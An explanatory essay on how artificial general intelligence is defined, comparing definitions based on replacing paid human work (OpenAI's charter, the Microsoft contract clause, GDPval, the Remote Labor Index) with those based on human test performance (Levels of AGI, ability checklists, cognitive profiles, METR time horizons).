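# Defining general AI capability without measuring machines against human performance

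## What does it mean to call an AI system generally capable?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system capable across a very wide range of tasks. Nobody has settled how wide the range must be, how capable the system must be, or what to compare it with. Most definitions compare it with people, requiring it to do their jobs or match their scores on tests. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who brought the term into use, calls the human level "an arbitrary point", as Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

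In September 2026 two executives announced that AGI had arrived, and neither named a test for it. One was Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September. He told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). In an interview recorded before the launch, he had called AGI "almost this blurry thing" for which people have their own definitions, and guessed that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would "cross most people's AGI threshold" (Stratechery, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*).

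Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and credited Astra. Huang had said much the same in March on Lex Fridman's podcast, where Fridman offered a test of sorts by asking whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). Roytburg (2026) noted in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that the September post did not mention that test. The AI critic Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*).

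The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) credits Brockman with using the definition in OpenAI's charter. But the AGI Society, a research association, examined both statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) and found no definition, test or threshold in either. Huang also had a financial interest in the claim, since Nvidia sold the chips that trained Astra and had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. That does not make the claim false, but without a test nobody can show whether it is true.

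### Capability, generality and benchmarks

Capability is what a system can achieve on a stated task with stated resources, whether or not anyone uses it for that task. Generality is the breadth of tasks over which a system is capable. A kitchen knife is more general than an egg slicer because it can cut bread as well as eggs, even though the slicer is better at eggs. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A driving test is a benchmark because every candidate performs the same manoeuvres and is marked against the same list of faults. The result stands in for how the person will drive after the test, which the examiner cannot observe.

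How general a system is does not determine how well it performs. Musser points out that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn by predicting the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks breadth alone is enough for AGI, and said in a 2023 essay with the computer scientist Peter Norvig that it had arrived with the language models. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, disagrees, arguing that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet first. The two could agree about everything current models do and still disagree about whether any of them is AGI.

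The words "with stated resources" matter because a model's score can depend heavily on how it is run. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts an AI system in unfamiliar game-like environments, without instructions, and scores how well it works out the rules and the goal. The same model, Astra, scored 99.9% in one set-up and 62.7% in another. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, the higher score came from a set-up that let the model keep its own reasoning from one move to the next. The benchmark's standard set-up discards that reasoning after every move, so that models from different companies compete on the same terms. We therefore can't say how capable Astra is at ARC-AGI-3 without specifying the set-up.

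### How the human comparison got into the term

The first known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security by the physicist Mark Gubrud. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could serve in essentially any industrial or military operation "where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". (The fuller wording is in METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.) Later definitions rely on the same two comparisons, one with the human brain and the other with the person who would otherwise do the job.

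Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's paper, and a second group of researchers coined the term again a few years later. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese account of the term and the disputes over it, describes how this happened. By about 2000, people were using "artificial intelligence" for chess programs and spam filters, and some researchers who still wanted to build thinking machines planned a book about that original ambition. They rejected "Real AI" as a title, and nobody much liked "Synthetic Intelligence". Shane Legg, who had just finished a master's degree and would later co-found DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" by email. Around 2005, Gubrud said in an online discussion that he had used the phrase in 1997. Legg recalls that the group responded by asking, roughly, who he was.

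Sources differ slightly on the dates. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates his suggestion to 2001, while Huxiu says the group settled on the name in 2002. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin's edited book was published in 2007.

The book's own definition does not compare the system with humans. It requires "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", the ability to solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was built. The definition is vague, but it shows that the people who spread the term could explain what they meant without referring to humans. The comparison came back when researchers set out to measure progress. Burnell and colleagues, who were all at Google DeepMind when they did the work, call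 human capabilities "a key reference point" and argue that a system with every cognitive capability people have would be a historic milestone.

Two kinds of definition now dominate. Economic-substitution definitions count a system as AGI when it can replace human workers in most paid work. The best-known is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Human-benchmark definitions count a system as AGI when it matches people on tests or on a list of mental abilities, as in the framework of Burnell and colleagues or Google DeepMind's earlier scale, Levels of AGI.

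### Task choice, unit and pass mark

It can be hard to tell whether a definition of general capability leaves people out, because a measure can use them as a reference point in its choice of tasks, its unit of difficulty or skill, or its pass mark. Even if one of these makes no reference to people, the others still might.

Chess shows this well, because chess programs (engines) have long played mostly against each other. The Elo system gives each player a rating and turns the gap between two ratings into a predicted result. If one engine leads another by $d$ points, its expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

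$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

In the Elo rating system, a chess engine rated 200 points above its opponent has an expected score of about 0.76 per game, so it should score about 76 points in 100 games. If it scores more, its rating rises. With enough games among enough engines, the results determine all the rating differences between them without any human players, so the unit of measurement doesn't depend on human performance.

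Chess engines can be rated by their games against each other, but the task still comes from people, who invented chess and chose the size of the board and how long each side may think. The top engine on the list is good at something that people happened to find interesting. The pass mark can also depend on people. Elo predictions use only the gaps between players' ratings, so adding 500 points to every engine would change no prediction. Nobody can therefore tell from the engine list alone whether an engine is "of grandmaster strength". Someone first has to tie the list to the ratings of human players, for instance by having engines play against people. The pass mark is then a human one, although the unit hasn't changed.

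Conversely, a test can mostly remove people from the choice of tasks and still use human performance as its unit of measurement. Suppose a program generates puzzles at random, and researchers grade each one by how many minutes a person needs to solve it. Nobody picks the individual puzzles, although whoever wrote the generator influenced what kinds of puzzles it produces.

Actual tests of AGI usually mix all of this together. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed ten tasks and counted success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. The tasks include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours. Human abilities inform both the choice of tasks and the standard for each, since "Oscar-calibre" means as good as the best human screenwriters. The threshold of eight, however, is just a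 number that Marcus and Brundage picked. Roytburg presents the list as a way to make concrete a definition based on the abilities of a well-educated adult, but very few such adults could write that screenplay. Forrester similarly complains that several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI.

ARC-AGI-3 relies on human performance even though its result is a plain percentage. Its designers built environments that human testers can solve, and they also compared the number of moves Astra made with the number the median human tester made. Astra needed fewer on 96% of the levels. The benchmark has no pass mark for AGI, and ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, cautions that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI.

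The pass mark can change the result greatly even when no human score is involved. According to Huxiu, Astra can work alone on jobs of about 12 hours if the user accepts success half the time, but only on jobs of 70 minutes if the user wants success 80% of the time. Someone has to choose the pass mark, because no fact about people or Astra determines it, and the sensible choice depends on what the measure is for.

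### What a definition is for

The researchers who adopted the term AGI used it mainly to name a research goal. Goertzel recalls that in the 1990s "people thought you were a nutcase" for talking about real thinking machines. A loose term was enough to bring like-minded researchers together, and they didn't have to decide when the goal would be met.

A forecast of AGI also needs a test that people on both sides accept. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, predicted in October 2026 that AGI would arrive by 2028 or 2029, after saying in December 2025 that it might be five to ten years away. That is a large shift if "AGI" meant the same thing on both occasions. Without an accepted test, people in 2029 won't be able to agree on whether Hassabis was right.

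Contracts are harder still, because the parties may want opposite answers. OpenAI and Microsoft once made AGI a trigger in their agreement, so a disagreement about what the word meant could have affected money and rights. They have since removed the trigger, and Huxiu reports that a fixed term has replaced it. At the September briefing, Brockman described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took his remarks as proof that AGI had become a marketing term. A law that put duties on the makers of AGI would need a criterion that a regulator or court could apply to a particular system, and The Next Web observes that no regulator currently certifies AGI.

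A warning about a dangerous AI capability has to come before the harm. OpenAI has set a warning threshold for hacking. A model reaches the company's "critical" level if it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. This definition doesn't use the term AGI or require comparing the model with human hackers. Astra was the first model to reach this level, and Fried reports that OpenAI slowed the release for more safety testing and limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

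Because the term is used in so many ways, it helps to have a way to judge definitions that doesn't depend on personal preference. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap developed one in the mid-twentieth century, when scholars were arguing about the meaning of "probability", and Chen (2026) applies it to intelligence in *On the universal definition of intelligence*. Carnap's method is for explication, his name for replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one that science can use. He thought such a problem has no right answer, only more and less satisfactory ones, and he proposed four tests for judging them.

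The new concept should be similar enough to the old one that people can use it in most of the same cases. Chen's example of a failure is to define intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres. The concept should also be exact, with rules of use that connect it to other scientific concepts, as the theory of molecular motion did for temperature. Chen warns against relying on words like "broad" and "complex", which readers can interpret as they please. The definition in the 2007 AGI book relies on them. The concept should be fruitful, meaning that researchers can use it to state many general laws. It should also be simple, though a simple definition that fails the other tests, such as the sprint time, is not worth much.

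These tests can conflict. In everyday speech, "fish" once covered nearly everything that lived in the sea, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes the mammals. The new concept was less similar to the everyday one, but it let zoologists make many true generalizations, and Carnap thought the change was worthwhile. A measure of AI capability that leaves out people will also be less similar to the ordinary concept, because comparison with people has been part of the ordinary meaning of AGI since Gubrud. The measure has to be more exact or more fruitful to justify that loss.

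Carnap also noticed that the scholars who attacked each other's definitions of probability were mostly defining different things. Some meant how strongly the evidence supports a claim, others meant how often an event happens in the long run, and Carnap concluded that no broader concept covers both. The arguments of September 2026 look very similar. Agüera y Arcas is talking about breadth, OpenAI's charter is about paid work, and Marcus and Brundage want to see particular feats. Quite possibly, no single definition can serve all of them.

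## How do definitions based on replacing human labour work?

Economic-substitution definitions use paid work as the test of general capability. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford University, proposed one in 2005, called the "employment test". To pass it, AI programs must do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of jobs they can do acceptably measures the field's progress. Nilsson argued for general systems that could learn a job from a teacher, as a new employee does, rather than thousands of programs each written for a single job.

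OpenAI's charter sets a higher standard. Its "highly autonomous systems" must "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so doing a job acceptably isn't enough. Every part of this measure depends on people: the tasks are those the labour market values, the unit is the amount of human work, and the pass mark is human performance.

### The charter's definition, phrase by phrase

"Highly autonomous" excludes tools that need constant direction, but the charter does not specify how much direction is too much. In many office jobs, working out what needs doing is a large part of the work. If a manager has to write a long brief, find the right files and check every figure afterwards, the manager is still doing some of the job.

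"Outperform humans" doesn't specify which humans, or at what. A system might keep accounts better than the average bookkeeper but worse than the best one, or write a slightly worse report than a consultant at a thousandth of the price. Fortune (2025) paraphrased OpenAI's definition as performing most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better. That version is easier to meet than the charter's own wording, because matching humans is enough and the word "cognitive" excludes cooking, building and nursing care.

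If a definition requires a system to do "most" human work, that presumably means more than half, but the share depends on whether work is counted by jobs or by wages. Suppose a clinic employs nine clerks at $40,000 a year each and one surgeon at $500,000. A system that replaces all the clerks does 90% of the jobs but only 42% of the work by wages. Surveys of AI researchers often avoid this problem by asking when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people.

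"Economically valuable" most naturally means work that somebody will pay for. The charter lists no occupations and sets no date, so the work that counts changes as the economy changes.

In its charter, OpenAI commits to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it if the rival comes close to building AGI first. It gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Anyone applying that rule would have to forecast the date of AGI, and counting jobs could give a very different date from counting wages.

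### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

The definition also had large financial implications. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, whose commercial rights would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause from the 2019 announcement to its end. For most of that time OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Fortune reports that Microsoft worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely.

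The companies apparently wanted a firmer definition than the charter's. In December 2024, the news site The Information described an undisclosed 2023 agreement, in a passage Willison quotes. Under the agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft.

The profit threshold would still have required judgement, even though a sum of money looks more exact than "most economically valuable work". The agreement referred to the ability to generate profits, so someone would have had to judge what a system could earn. Profit also depends on competitors. If a rival gave away an equally good model, OpenAI's earnings would fall even though its own model was as capable as before. Google's parent company has earned far more than $100 billion, mostly from advertising,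 but nobody considers its search engine AGI. The threshold makes sense as an investment term, since it protects investors until they have their return, but it does not work as a definition of general capability.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement, under which an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first, and the two companies would share revenue until verification (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft's rights to models and products, however, now ran to 2032 and covered models built after AGI. OpenAI's announcement of the agreement gave no criterion for the panel to apply. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed.

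Two months later they dropped the idea. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. A court can check a date or a payment cap without expert testimony on intelligence.

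### Measuring how much paid work AI can do

OpenAI built a benchmark of paid work and named it GDPval, after gross domestic product. Tejal Patwardhan, who led the project, called it "a key way for us to measure progress towards our goal of AGI" (Axios, *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work*, 2025).

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) started from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it selected the occupations with the largest total wages, keeping only those in which at least 60% of the tasks are digital. This produced 44 occupations, including lawyers, registered nurses and mechanical engineers, which together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, often with files attached, and a finished product such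 as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

To score a model, other experts in the same occupation compare its work with the professional's without being told which is which. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the original study, matching or beating the professional in 47.6% of comparisons on a subset of 220 tasks. Two experts judging the same pair agreed only 71% of the time, so the results depend a good deal on the judges' taste.

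Scores have risen since, though the figures are patchier. An unsigned blog post, *GPT-5.4 Matches Human Experts Across 44 Professional Occupations*, gives 83% for an OpenAI model. The most recent rankings compare models only with each other, so they don't show whether the leading model does better work than a person. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* in autumn 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with an Elo rating of 1866, nine points above Meta's Muse Wonder and well within the margin of error.

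Patwardhan and colleagues also worked out how much time a model would save an expert who has to check its work. Let $H$ be the time the expert needs alone, $M$ the model's time, $R$ the time for a review and $w$ the chance that the model's product beats the expert's. If the expert tries the model once, and does the task from scratch when the result isn't good enough, the expected time is

$$T = M + R + (1 - w)H$$

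For GPT-5, $H$ averaged 404 minutes, $R$ was 109 minutes and $w$ was 0.39. The model took about four and a half minutes, so $T \approx 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 360$ minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert, but an expert using GPT-5 was only 1.12 times as fast as one working alone. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the expert would have been faster working alone. Nearly all of the possible saving depends on whether somebody has to check the work, which is a good reason for the charter to require autonomy.

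*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests larger pieces of work. It contains 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, each with the client's brief, the input files and the work a professional delivered. One project asks for a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and another asks for a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

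In October 2025 the best AI agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In late October 2026 Scale Labs, which runs the evaluations, listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% (51 of 240 projects) and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83% (50 of 240).

Some of the rise comes from giving agents more resources and support. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. By mid-2026 the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5. Agents also had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. But three models with the new set-up scored from 6.3% to 15.8%, so the choice of model clearly mattered too.

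Human judges are still essential here. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models, but it passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, while human judges passed GPT-5.5 on 6.25%. For one commission, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture supposedly showed was crude and untextured, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file.

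The index also shows that it matters whether "most" is measured by the number of projects or by their dollar value. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but those were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%. Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 but earned less.

In the same month, two careful measurements of economically valuable work gave best scores of 47.6% (GDPval) and 2.5% (the Remote Labor Index). GDPval's tasks come with full context and mostly require documents. When its designers cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. The Remote Labor Index has far more design, video and 3D work, in which an agent must operate specialist software and notice when something looks wrong. Neither includes physical labour or work that involves talking to clients or colleagues.

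In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to show that AI could take over a whole profession. Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, later tried models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. This score is the share of points earned on a marking scheme. It does not mean that AI could do 65% of Epoch's work, because a report that earns 65% of the points may still be sent back to its writer.

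### The moving basket

Even a perfect survey of paid work would not give a stable measure of AI capability, because AI changes what work is worth. Suppose that $60 of every $100 in wages pays for tasks that AI learns to do as well as people. AI can then do 60% of economically valuable work, which meets a definition that requires "most" of it. Competition then cuts the price of those tasks by 95%, so the work that used to cost $60 costs $3, while the remaining work still costs $40. A new survey would find $43 of work, of which AI does $3, or 7%. The AI would no longer meet the definition, even though it can do everything it could do before.

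In general, if AI takes over a share $s$ of the work by value and the price falls to a fraction $p$ of what it was, AI's share of the new basket is

$$s' = \frac{ps}{ps + (1 - s)}$$

This assumes that people buy the same amount of everything. People usually buy more of something when it gets cheaper, but they would have to buy more than 13 times as much of the automated work before it made up half of spending again. If they instead used the $57 they had saved to buy more human work, AI's share of spending would fall to 3%.

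Economists who track consumer prices face the same problem, and one solution is to keep the basket of goods fixed. Mazeika and colleagues do this with a figure they call "autoflation", the percentage fall in the cost of completing their 240 projects when a buyer uses the cheapest method that works for each. In the example above, a fixed basket that cost $100 now costs $43, so autoflation is 57% however people spend their savings.

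However, a fixed basket of projects goes out of date. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork from November 2026, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that clients were combining tasks in new ways. In ten years, a system that completed all 240 projects might be doing work that hardly anyone still orders.

Mazeika and colleagues respond that the electronic calculator put human calculators out of work, but those people could retrain, and the machine could not do their new jobs. They argue that an AI that could do all current remote work, without having been tuned to those particular tasks, would probably have general skills and could learn new jobs as they appeared. I think this is right, but it changes what the definition measures. Success on the basket of current work becomes evidence of an ability to learn jobs, much like the one Nilsson wanted, and a system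 could have that ability whatever the current price of its work.

### Prices, laws and unpaid work

A definition based on replacing workers can mean that AI could replace them or that it has done so. The number of workers a system replaces can depend on laws and prices, even if the system itself stays the same. A system that reads X-rays better than radiologists do will replace few of them in a country where the law requires a doctor to examine every image, and perhaps many in a country without that law. A system that costs $20 an hour to run will replace someone who earns $30 an hour but not someone who earns $10, until cheaper chips bring the cost down.

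If the test is actual replacement, AGI becomes a claim about effects on society, closer to what people call "transformative AI". The charter's word "outperform" suggests that the test is whether machines can do the work, and GDPval follows this reading. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread because regulations, habits and procedures had to change first. Testing models directly avoids the wait for employment figures. Prices and laws still affect the test, however, because GDPval uses wages to choose its occupations. For example, a licensing rule that raises lawyers' pay by keeping out competitors also makes legal work count for more.

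A measure weighted by wages gives no weight to unpaid work. A parent and a nursery teacher may do much the same things, but only the teacher's work counts. The measure also gives very little weight to some of the hardest things people do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. Few people earn a living solving such problems, so Astra could do all of that work and barely change the measure.

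Under the charter's definition, a system would also get no credit for work that nobody has ever been employed to do because no staff could finish it in time. For example, a hospital might like someone to read every new medical paper each morning and compare it with every patient's file, but no such job exists.

### The case for an economic definition

These definitions track something people care about. A student choosing a trade and a finance ministry that depends on income tax both want to know how much paid work machines will be able to do, and they can learn little about that from a score on a reasoning test. Whether a client would accept the work is also a more demanding standard than most benchmarks apply. Astra, for example, scored 98% on very hard mathematics but about 21% on freelance projects.

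AGI may have been an economic concept from the start, since Gubrud's 1997 definition already described machines substituting for human intelligence. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in a sentence about benefiting all of humanity, and later warns against uses of AGI that would "unduly concentrate power". Whether AGI benefits everyone and whether it concentrates power both depend a lot on how many people can still earn a living from their work.

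From this point of view, the moving basket is less of a problem. If AI does 60% of the old work and most spending then goes to things that only people can do, human labour still matters a great deal, and 7% is the more useful figure for a worker in that economy. But it would badly mislead an engineer who wanted to know whether the AI had become less capable.

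## How do definitions based on human test performance work?

Human-benchmark definitions rely on tests and lists of mental abilities, so an ability such as following the plot of a film counts even though hardly anyone is paid for it. The oldest test of this kind is Alan Turing's from 1950, in which a person exchanges written messages with a hidden partner and decides whether the partner is human. Language models pass some versions of it, but Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues object in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) that in practice the test often shows how easy it is to fool people. Newer definitions replace Turing's single conversation with many separate measurements.

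### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues grade a system's performance and its breadth separately. Performance is how the system compares with people at a given task, and it has five levels above "No AI":

| Level | Required performance | Example on a narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Smart speakers |
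| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Spelling and grammar checkers |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, a chess computer |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

A general system reaches a level when it meets that standard on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and competing models "Emerging AGI", because the models could write short essays and simple code competently but were weak at mathematics and factual accuracy. They thought that "Competent AGI" came closest to many earlier definitions, and that OpenAI's charter described something closer to "Exceptional AGI".

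Morris and colleagues compare a system only with "skilled adults", meaning people who have the relevant skill. They compare English writing, for example, with that of literate, fluent adults. Including people without the skill can make a weak system look strong. Suppose that 30 of a town's 1,000 adults can read Finnish. A program that knows ten words of Finnish would translate it better than 97% of the town, but worse than all 30 readers.

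Comparing a machine with people skilled at each task sets a sensible standard for each task but a very high one for all of them together. A Competent AGI has to match the median lawyer at law, the median programmer at programming and the median Finnish translator at Finnish. No living person can do that across most cognitive tasks, so none would count as a Competent AGI.

Morris and colleagues did not choose the tasks. They wanted a "living benchmark" that testers would keep adding to. They hesitated to specify what share of the tasks a system must pass, saying only that it would be very high and probably below 100%. Two people could therefore accept every level in the table and still disagree about whether a system that reaches the human median on 85% of tasks qualifies.

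Percentiles also don't measure capability in equal steps. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. Moving from the 50th to the 90th percentile could be a bigger or smaller improvement than moving from the 90th to the 99th, depending on how widely people's skills vary. Percentiles also can't distinguish between programs that outperform every human, so a program that barely beats the world champion gets the same grade as one the champion could never come close to beating.

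### Ten abilities from intelligence testing

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is more specific about the tasks. It defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the classification of human mental abilities behind most modern IQ tests.

Psychologists drew that map with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding scores that rise and fall together. If people who remember long lists of digits also tend to remember long lists of words, but are no better than others at keeping a musical beat, then both memory tasks probably depend on one ability. After a century of such studies, the theory has dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, fewer broad ones above them, and a single factor of general intelligence at the top.

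Hendrycks and colleagues test ten broad abilities. Each contributes up to 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% means AGI.

| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, clear prose | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
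| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what one has just learned | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing them | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
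| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

These scores are out of date. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and a year later Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on the project's website. The pattern is still informative, because GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, and few people have a profile like that.

The definition is a specification, not a fixed set of questions. It includes sample items, such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, and anyone can assess a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. It is therefore hard for a developer to train a model on the answers, but two careful assessors could give the same system different scores.

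The definition requires a score of 100% for AGI, and a system with that score has no missing abilities, whatever the weights are. The weights therefore affect only how far away AGI appears to be. Equal weights can hide a missing ability in a system that scores lower. For example, a system that could never store a new memory might still score 90%.

GPT-5's total score depends on how the abilities are grouped. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version of Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory with 16 broad abilities, one of which is long-term storage and retrieval. If Hendrycks and colleagues had also treated storage and retrieval as one ability, GPT-5's two memory scores would be replaced by their average, 2 out of 10, and its total would be 55 out of 90, or 61%.

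*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) changes the averaging instead, on the grounds that in people an extreme deficiency in one ability usually impairs the whole. If $s_i$ is the score on ability $i$, from 0 to 1, a family of averages is

$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. Lower values of $p$ give weak abilities more influence. With $p = 0.5$, GPT-5 gets 49%, and as $p$ approaches zero, so does its score, because it lacks one ability entirely. The best value of $p$ depends on whether other abilities can make up for the missing one, as a notebook can for a forgetful person, and nobody can determine that from the ten scores alone.

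The choice of abilities matters even more. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch, because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives half the total weight to sensorimotor ability. A chatbot with perfect reasoning and no body could score 100% on the first measure but would score 50% on the second. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reasonably asks researchers to disclose such choices, since the weights and adapted tests, unlike the theory, don't long predate the interest in certifying AGI.

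### Profiles instead of a single score

Burnell and colleagues, including Morris, list abilities without adding them up. The eight basic faculties are perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

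Under this protocol, researchers would test a system on several tasks for each faculty, keeping the tasks private so that developers can't train on them. A large sample of people would then do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. For each faculty, the system's result is the percentage of the sample that it outperforms, and the ten percentages make up its "cognitive profile".

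A profile can show that a system has, for example, excellent reasoning and no memory, but someone still has to decide which profiles are good enough. The obvious choice is to require a score above the human median on all ten faculties, but most people in the sample would fail that test. If the faculties were unrelated, a person would have a one in two chance of beating the median on each, and only one person in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ would beat it on all ten. Human abilities are somewhat correlated, so the real share is higher.

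The protocol is mostly a plan so far. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with three hypothetical systems and report large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### Measuring difficulty in human hours

METR uses human working time mainly as a unit of measurement. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the system works. When AI agents succeed, they typically finish several times faster than a person would.

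METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (so two hours and eight hours average to four). It then runs an AI agent six times on each task, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time $t$. The curve has the form

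$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For example, a model with a horizon of 12 hours and $\beta = 0.6$ would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 71 minutes.

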